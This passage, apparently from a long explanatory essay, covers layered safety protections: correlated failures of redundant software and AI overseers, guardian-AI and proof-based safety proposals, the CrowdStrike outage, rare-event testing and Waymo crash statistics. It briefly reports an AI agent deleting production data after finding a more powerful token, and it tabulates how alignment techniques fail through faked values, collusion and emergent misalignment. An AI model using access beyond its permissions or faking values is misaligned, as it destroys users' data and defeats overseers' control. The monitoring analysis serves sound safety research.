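| Second model that checks commands before they run | Probably, if it treated every deletion as dangerous |
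| Human confirmation | Probably, if the person noticed that production data was at stake |
| Token limited to web addresses | Yes; Railway would have refused the command |
| Delayed deletion | Yes; PocketOS could have cancelled it |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Mostly; only changes since the last backup would be missing |

The layers that would almost certainly have worked did not depend on identifying the agent's intentions. A limited token blocks deletion whether the agent is confused, malicious or following a bad order, and it still does so after the company switches to a new model. In this respect, permissions resemble the simple, verified part of an override controller. Engineers call the practice of giving each program only the access its task requires least privilege.

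However, permissions are crude: an agent that cleans up old data needs permission to delete, and that permission covers new data too. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment needed access to every file to be of any use. When an agent must have broad access, delaying deletions protects better than prohibiting them, because the agent can do its work and a person can still reverse a mistake. Delayed deletion can't recall an email that has been sent or recover a payment that a stranger has already withdrawn.

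### A guardian that estimates risk

Between crude permissions and monitors that look for one property at a time, some researchers want to put a guardian AI that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe one version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories that fit the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. If T is a theory, D the data and a the proposed action, the estimated risk is

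P(harm | a, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) P(harm | a, T).

The guardian blocks the action if the risk exceeds a set limit. Suppose that an agent wants to delete a storage volume. The evidence makes it 95% likely that the volume holds only test data, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and 5% likely that production uses the volume too, in which case harm is certain. The total risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.1%,

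so a limit of 1% would block the deletion. An agent that acted on the likeliest theory alone would put the risk at 0.1% and go ahead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper that Bengio co-wrote, goes further and searches for theories that are both plausible and alarming, so that the guardian can base its limit on them.

All of this assumes that the list includes a correct theory. If no theory includes the possibility that the backups are on the same volume, the calculation cannot account for their loss. A neural network would also have to approximate the probabilities, since nobody can enumerate every theory, and its approximation may be worst in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to improve with more computation, and argue that a system without goals has no motive to mislead its users. Even without that motive, a predictor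 can still make mistakes, which are a more common way for it to fail than deception.

The limit is hard to choose. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk just under 0.01%, would cause about one harmful event a day without exceeding a limit of 0.01%. A much lower limit could block so many useful actions that operators would switch the guardian off. Someone also has to define harm, which is much easier for lost data than for deception.

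*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for safety to be proved rather than estimated. Its design combines a world model that describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that must prove that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The proof may show that a violation is impossible or only that its probability stays below some figure. As in the Simplex architecture, the AI itself can be arbitrarily complex.

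Such a proof seems achievable for the deleted database, because a cloud provider's software follows exact rules and a program can check the condition "never remove the last copy of production data". The main objection concerns situations that don't follow such exact rules. A guarantee may be worthless if its model of the world is wrong, as with the braking distance that assumed a dry road, and no one has an exact model of a person reading a chatbot's advice.

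Defenders of the approach can answer that experts can at least inspect the assumptions in an explicit model, which they cannot do when the assumptions are buried in a neural network. The system can also compare the model's predictions with events and fall back to a safe state when they disagree. This fallback is a convincing answer for slow processes that have a safe state to return to, but a weaker one where the first wrong prediction already results in an accident.

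Both ideas have moved from papers to funded programmes. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which grew out of the proof-based approach. The programme began with areas such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

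## Why protective layers fail together

Adding protective layers looks very effective if they fail independently. If three layers each miss one dangerous case in 100, the probability that all three miss the same case is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables all three at once, such as fog or a power cut. Engineers call this the beta-factor model. If Q is each layer's failure rate and β is the share of its failures that have the common cause, all three fail together at a rate of about

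βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001.

The joint failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the rate for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would shrink only the 0.0000007 that comes from the layers failing independently. To reduce the joint rate even to two in a million, the designers would have to cut the portion of each layer's failures that is shared from 10% to 0.01%.

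According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of a manual for reliability software, this is the most basic model of common-cause failure, because it assumes that the cause always disables every part. Real causes are often milder. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, count 405 common-cause events at American nuclear power plants between 1997 and 2020, of which only 69 were complete failures. Nuclear analysts therefore estimate how likely each number of parts is to fail:

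α_k = n_k / (n_1 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of m similar parts failed. For one type of pump installed in pairs, α_2 is about 1.1%, so roughly one failure in 90 involves both pumps. For failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperatures, it is about 3.5%.

Common-cause events at these plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. AI developers have much shorter records to learn from, and retraining a model can make its old record misleading.

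### What the Swiss cheese picture leaves out

In the best-known model of layered protection, by the psychologist James Reason, each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up, as Dung and Mai explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

The picture does not show how often the holes line up, or why. A single event can open a hole in several slices at once. The San Francisco blackout, for example, darkened the traffic signals and also overwhelmed the staff who were supposed to help cars with them. A straight path through all the slices is therefore not necessarily as rare as it would be if each slice had been cut separately.

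The Swiss cheese model also leaves out two problems with real protective layers. A layer can create a hazard, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Adding a reviewer can also weaken the layer before it, because a reviewer who expects somebody else to test the whole program may not test it.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

One way to avoid shared weaknesses is to have different people build each layer. In N-version programming, several programmers work separately from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

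Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

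Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99.0% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Similar teaching did not explain the result, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, all of them among the 231.

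The experiment covered a single problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the student with the most experience of such systems also wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the programs fail independently, but not that it is useless.

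### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine everyone who could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail on a random input is

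E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)],

where E is an average over all inputs. If the versions failed independently, the probability would be just (E[θ(x)])². The variance, Var[θ(x)], measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions of a program fail on each hard input, and no version fails on any other input. On average, a version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, two versions picked at random fail together on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the two versions contain different mistakes, as long as those mistakes cause failures on the same inputs.

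Unexpected situations are often hard inputs of this kind. On a clear, ordinary street, nearly every pedestrian detector works. If smoke covers the street and a truck lies on its side, the detector, its monitor and a remote agent looking at the camera image may all perform poorly. The agent shares no software with the detector, but both depend on the same poor view.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many extra versions such inputs might require. In their invented example, a version fails on average once in 5,000 inputs, and no input defeats more than 10% of versions. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the hard inputs taken into account, achieving that failure rate takes 17 versions.

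Adding voters can even make errors more likely. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen versions is wrong 64.8% of the time.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, so people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It is also cheap to have one model check another's work. Both uses depend on the models making different mistakes.

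In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

In the comparison of 71 models, models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5. A developer who picks the two best models from rival companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

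When a model grades others by comparing their answers with its own, it marks shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A guard model could miss a dangerous answer for the same reason.

Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

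The vote beat the average model, which was right about 75% of the time. But if 15 models with that average accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models did not have. Such questions make the models appear to share more misconceptions than they do, although missing information can also defeat several protective layers on a road.

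Manrique and colleagues also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company had made them. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since two accurate models must agree on most questions.

### Overseers that accept the same false claim

Many monitors only accept or reject, so what matters is how often two of them are wrong about the same case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this for pairs drawn from 15 open models, which judged whether claims were true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two overseers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

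p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The researchers compared the models' own yes-or-no verdicts with those of activation probes, which read a model's internal states, after adjusting for how often each said "true". With probes, the share of false claims that both overseers accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this improvement came from greater accuracy, and the overseers became no more independent. The part due to chance overlap, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

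Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than model family when choosing an overseer.

That conclusion fits overseers that make many errors, as these did. Applying the formula to rarer errors gives a different result:

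| Cases each layer misses | Correlation of errors | Cases both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.37% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% |

When each layer misses only 1% of cases, nearly all the joint misses come from correlation between the layers' errors. Lowering that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent about a quarter of the joint misses, but the layers would still fail together 27 times as often as independent ones. The experiment does not establish how strongly such rare errors are correlated, which a designer of safety-critical systems would need to know.

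### Seven alignment techniques and how they fail

Developers also combine techniques that are meant to give a model good values in the first place. Dung and Mai compared seven of these:

- Human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
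- Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering alters the internal activations linked to a trait such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is the proposed predictor without goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They then asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. The technique may cost too much for companies to adopt, or capabilities may advance too far or too suddenly. A model may learn early on to fake good values, or several models may collude. Narrow training may cause emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing one, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

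| Technique | High cost | Capability jump | Faked values | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
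| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation need few resources and fit current training methods, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because poor carry-over to new situations is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. It also makes every other technique except Scientist AI fail, which is a serious weakness in systems that have to deal with unexpected situations.

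Dung and Mai based these entries on argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same "yes" might still fail in different cases. Their text is less favourable than their table in places, describing iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI as vulnerable to capability jumps. Nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of a leading model's training, let alone alongside representation engineering. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, which might catch some failures that all seven techniques allow.

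### The CrowdStrike outage

Identical copies of a protective layer are the most likely to fail together, because they share the same faults. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals had to postpone appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

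Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect attacks that an ordinary program would miss. An error there can crash the whole computer. The update contained a detection rule that used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20 and so tried to read one that did not exist. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the update because both were built on the same false assumption, that Falcon would supply 21 values.

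Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but many of them belonged to large organisations that had installed Falcon on nearly every machine. A spare server was no help if it ran Falcon too. Macs and Linux computers kept working, because the update was only for Windows.

### Making layers fail differently

The mathematics of hard inputs also shows how layers can do better. Suppose that two layers, A and B, come from different kinds of design, so that different inputs are hard for each. The probability that both fail is then

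E[θ_A(x)θ_B(x)] = E[θ_A(x)] E[θ_B(x)] + Cov[θ_A(x), θ_B(x)].

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both designs. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative and the layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

The simplest way to seek differences between protective layers is to have different developers build them, but the evidence that this works is weak. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written at two universities shared faults, and AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

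In the one direct test, separate training data did little to make probes fail independently. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on different halves of their data. This lowered the correlation by about 0.04 for one type of probe and not at all for the other, and the rate of shared errors did not change. Both halves came from the same datasets, so the experiment did not test a monitor trained on streets in another country or season, which might differ more from the model it checks.

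Using different sensors helps when the common cause acts on the sensors themselves. In the simulated robot tests described earlier, a wrist camera helped greatly when the outside camera moved, but not when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. From the nuclear data, Ma and colleagues estimate that failures with environmental causes are two to three times as likely as average to involve several parts, which suggests that designers should prioritise differences in how parts respond to their surroundings. But a radar and a camera gain little independence if a single neural network interprets both and has never learned to recognise a fallen tree.

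The most promising remedy is to make the layers work on different principles. Dario and colleagues' results are encouraging. Their three runway monitors, which cover the operational design domain (ODD), image properties and model scope, missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the detector's 447 errors. If the monitors had failed independently, all three would have missed the same 220 or so errors, and they actually missed 232. Nearly all the remaining hazard therefore came from the weakness of each monitor rather than from shared failures. This holds only for that test, since image noise can disturb both the detector and the monitor of its internal values.

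Permissions have even less in common with an agent than a guard model does, so they still work when both models make the same mistake. But permissions can fail along with the agent if a company lets the agent change them or, as PocketOS did, keeps a more powerful token where the agent can find it.

Layers with different designs can also be incompatible, as Uber's and Volvo's braking systems were in the 2018 crash. Designers who add a different layer therefore need a rule for what happens when the layers conflict.

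When many machines run identical copies of a system, developers can update them in stages instead of all at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the affected computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases. Staging delays protection against new attacks, and it works best for faults that appear quickly. A self-driving software update that mishandles a rare kind of road closure could reach every car before any of them encounters one.

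Operators can also look for shared errors while a system is running. Gorbett and colleagues pair opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two overseers both accept both claims, they must share an error, and operators can detect it without knowing the right answer. The check misses errors when overseers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

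Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware engineers, who look for causes that could defeat several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than expecting diversity to arise by chance. Testing can help with this, but it can also make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which fixing faults makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. If developers correct every layer using the same test cases, the remaining faults will tend to be in situations that none of those cases covered.

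## Testing for rare failures and arguing that a system is safe enough

Protective layers that look strong separately can fail together, so developers cannot reliably calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They can instead run the whole system and count its failures. This works well for common failures but is impractical for the rare ones that matter most.

### How many miles are enough

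If a car fails at a rate F per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, a developer needs a clean record so long that a car with rate F would achieve it only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/F.

Equivalently, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to American roads, where crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table extends their figures using the same calculation.

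| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles, after a record with none | 3.9 million |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, after a record with none | 275 million |
| The same, after a record with one death | 435 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. A car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death.

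### Why an update weakens the count

Aviation's strictest target, about one failure per billion flight hours, is far harder to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether testing could ever demonstrate such reliability. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

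t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours must already have strong reasons to trust the program to be that confident, and nearly all of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

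Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total amount of testing rose by a factor of almost 12.

Fixes also weaken the earlier evidence. Most software reliability models assume that every fix works, but a fix can add a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix from testing is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, during which its software would probably change many times. Ignoring all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, since most of the software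 stays the same, but counting them all would mean assuming that the update made nothing worse.

A changed environment causes a similar problem, because a program's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's failure rate in one environment into its rate in another. A million miles of driving on dry roads in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that a self-driving car will be safe in snow.

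According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Looking for hazards before testing

Developers can find some failures sooner by thinking through what could go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, has four steps:

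1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. People and companies count as controllers too.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
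4. They work out what could cause each of these mistakes, such as missing feedback or a false belief about the situation, and write requirements that prevent it.

Applied to a driverless car's command to pull over after a collision, the third step might produce this list:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The car stays in a fast lane after a minor bump |
| Given when it should not be | The car moves with a pedestrian trapped underneath |
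| Wrong time | The car moves before a rescuer has stepped clear |
| Wrong duration | The car stops halfway into the next lane |

The second row describes the 2023 Cruise crash. No broken part caused the car to pull over, so an analysis of broken parts alone would probably have missed the danger. The fourth step would then produce the rule already described, that the car stays still until it has located everyone. But the table is easy to write after the crash, and the method depends on analysts thinking of the pedestrian beforehand. The method also doesn't estimate how often each mistake will happen.

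Some hazards are also hard to turn into requirements that a monitor can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't tell the two apart well enough.

### Searching in simulation

Developers test a system in simulation by describing a scenario, such as a car cutting in front of a lorry, and then varying the speeds, distances and weather. The number of scenarios they simulate is a poor measure of how much they have tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the driving.

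Failures can also be near-copies of one another. *Dynasto* (2026) searches for both dangerous starting positions and dangerous behaviour by another driver, and discards collisions that the other driver caused by moving unrealistically. It found about 200 different failures in each driving system it tested, then grouped them into about 12 patterns. Engineers can investigate 12 patterns much more easily than 200 separate failures, and fixing one pattern may prevent many failures.

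Random simulation, like road testing, rarely finds failures in a good system. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the system fail. The adversary needs no access to the system's internals. At each step it adds a disturbance, such as an error in a measured position, and the simulator calculates what happens next. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces the method to tests of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

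Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the software that plans the path of a commercial driverless lorry. A vehicle merged in front of the lorry, and the adversary added errors to the position that the lorry's software received. If p(a) is the probability density of a disturbance a, and d the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, the adversary's reward was

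- log p(a) at each step before the end
- 0 at the end of a run with a collision
- −α − c·d at the end of a run without one.

The constants α and c set the penalties for failing to cause a collision and for leaving a wide gap. Because log p(a) is higher for more likely disturbances, the adversary should look for the most plausible errors that lead to a crash.

The researchers also tested diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generator of position errors, keeps the 30% of its examples that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the generator on those. After 1,000 training runs for each method, the results were:

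| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 runs without a collision show only that random errors cause one in less than about 0.15% of runs. The other two methods did find collisions. Adaptive stress testing found far more than diffusion-based sampling, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern and needed less likely errors. Diffusion-based sampling found nine, with errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. In four of the nine, the lorry would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

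Both methods deliberately made crashes more common, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often the lorry would crash. Warner and colleagues chose the size of the errors as an upper limit for acceptable sensors instead of measuring it on real ones, and they did not compare the simulation with a real lorry. The tests covered only errors in another vehicle's position, so they could not show what the planner does at a flooded road, for example.

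### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in a simulation and then corrects for this, so it can estimate the true failure rate. If p(y) is the normal probability of an event sequence y and q(y) its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts with the weight

p(y) / q(y).

Suppose a car crashes only if its camera misses a pedestrian and its radar fails in the same second. Each happens independently once in 1,000 trials, so the true crash rate is one in a million. In the altered simulation, each happens half the time. About 250 of 1,000 runs then end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

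(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.000004.

The estimated rate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 5%. Ordinary simulation would need about 330 million runs for the same precision.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered simulation leaves out a way to fail. Suppose low sun also makes the car crash once in 100,000 trials, but the designers did not make low sun more common. A thousand runs would almost certainly include no crash caused by low sun, so nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. The estimate would still be about one in a million, although the true rate would be 11 times as high.

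A related method, subset simulation, divides a rare failure into steps that are easier to observe. A developer might estimate how often two cars come within ten metres of each other, how often cars that get that close come within one metre, and how often those cars then collide. If each probability is 1%, the failure rate is again one in a million, but every step is common enough to measure.

Estimates like these are necessary for language models because the models generate words partly at random. The same prompt may lead to a harmless action nearly every time but, very rarely, to a disastrous one. If people ran a billion agent tasks a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per task would happen about once a day.

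In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They sample from the copy and weight the results by how likely the original model was to write the same text. During the adjustment, they check whether a few samples dominate the estimate, and if so, they keep the copy closer to the original.

The tests covered more than 300 events whose true probabilities could be estimated independently. For particular pieces of text with a probability below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to adjust the copy. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates of these probabilities were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is imprecise, but it can distinguish a risk of one in a billion from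 one in a million.

The larger of the two models had about 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than today's leading models, and the events were simpler than an agent deleting a database. The method also needs a score that measures progress towards the event. Because the method estimates the risk for a given prompt, developers still have to find the prompts worth testing.

### Breaking things on purpose

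A protective layer may go for months without facing a real emergency, which leaves little evidence that it works. Engineers can test it through fault injection, in which they deliberately disturb a component or signal and observe how the rest of the system responds. *EAST* (2026) applies this to simulated robots and links each kind of safety violation to faults that could test for it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the inputs to an AI that estimates a battery's charge get stuck at fixed values.

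Engineers can test a car's safety layer by simulating the main driving model's mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records the model's commands on an empty simulated road and replays them with an obstacle in the way, as if the model had missed it. This gives every safety layer in the comparison the same mistake to handle. The obstacle may be an ordinary one, so the test does not show whether a safety layer would also detect obstacles that are hard for the main model.

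The danger of a fault also depends on when it occurs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* injects wrong route commands near checkpoints and the edges of restricted areas, where the monitor has to react while the vehicle can still recover. The same command might be harmless on an open road.

Engineers can also switch off the protective mechanisms and see whether their tests detect the change. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) did this for software that controls which tools an AI agent may use. All 43 tests passed on the intact software.

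| Mechanism disabled or bypassed | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Eligibility checks | 15 |
| Denials | 4 |
| Protection after an unknown outcome | 3 |
| Projection | 2 |
| Memory of completed responses | 2 |

The tests detected all five changes, but only two of the 43 tests would have detected that the agent had lost its memory of completed responses. If someone later removed those two, the memory mechanism could fail unnoticed. In another experiment, the researchers killed the program mid-task and restarted it. All 60 runs reported success, even when the program had repeated an action, so a test that checked only for a success message would have missed the duplicates.

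Fault injection can provide evidence much faster than waiting for real mistakes. If a driving model makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive about three million miles to produce 300 mistakes. Engineers could quickly inject 300 in a simulator, and if the safety layer caught them all, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 1%. Multiplying that rate by the model's mistake rate suggests at most one uncaught mistake per million miles. This holds only if real mistakes are no harder to catch than injected ones, and they can be harder when a common cause, such as fog, impairs both the model and the safety layer.

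### What the crash record shows

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers on injuries. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
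| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |

The injury result rests on about 180 crashes, so chance variation leaves an uncertainty of roughly 15% in Waymo's own rate, far too little to explain a fivefold difference. The distance driven is still too short to compare death rates. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over this distance, and Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

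Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the main conclusion does not depend on the assumption.

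Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, while the sample in Austin was too small to show much.

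The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The lower rate of being rear-ended suggests that the cars did not avoid hitting others by braking so erratically that other drivers hit them. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish theirs.

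The comparison is with all human drivers, including tired and drunk ones, so the advantage over an attentive, sober driver is probably smaller. The data also combine many versions of the software and include no city with much snow.

These good results do not rule out repeated failures in rare situations. Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes, leading to recalls in June and November 2026. It also counts only crashes, so it omits cases where a car drives past a road worker without hitting anyone or blocks an ambulance.

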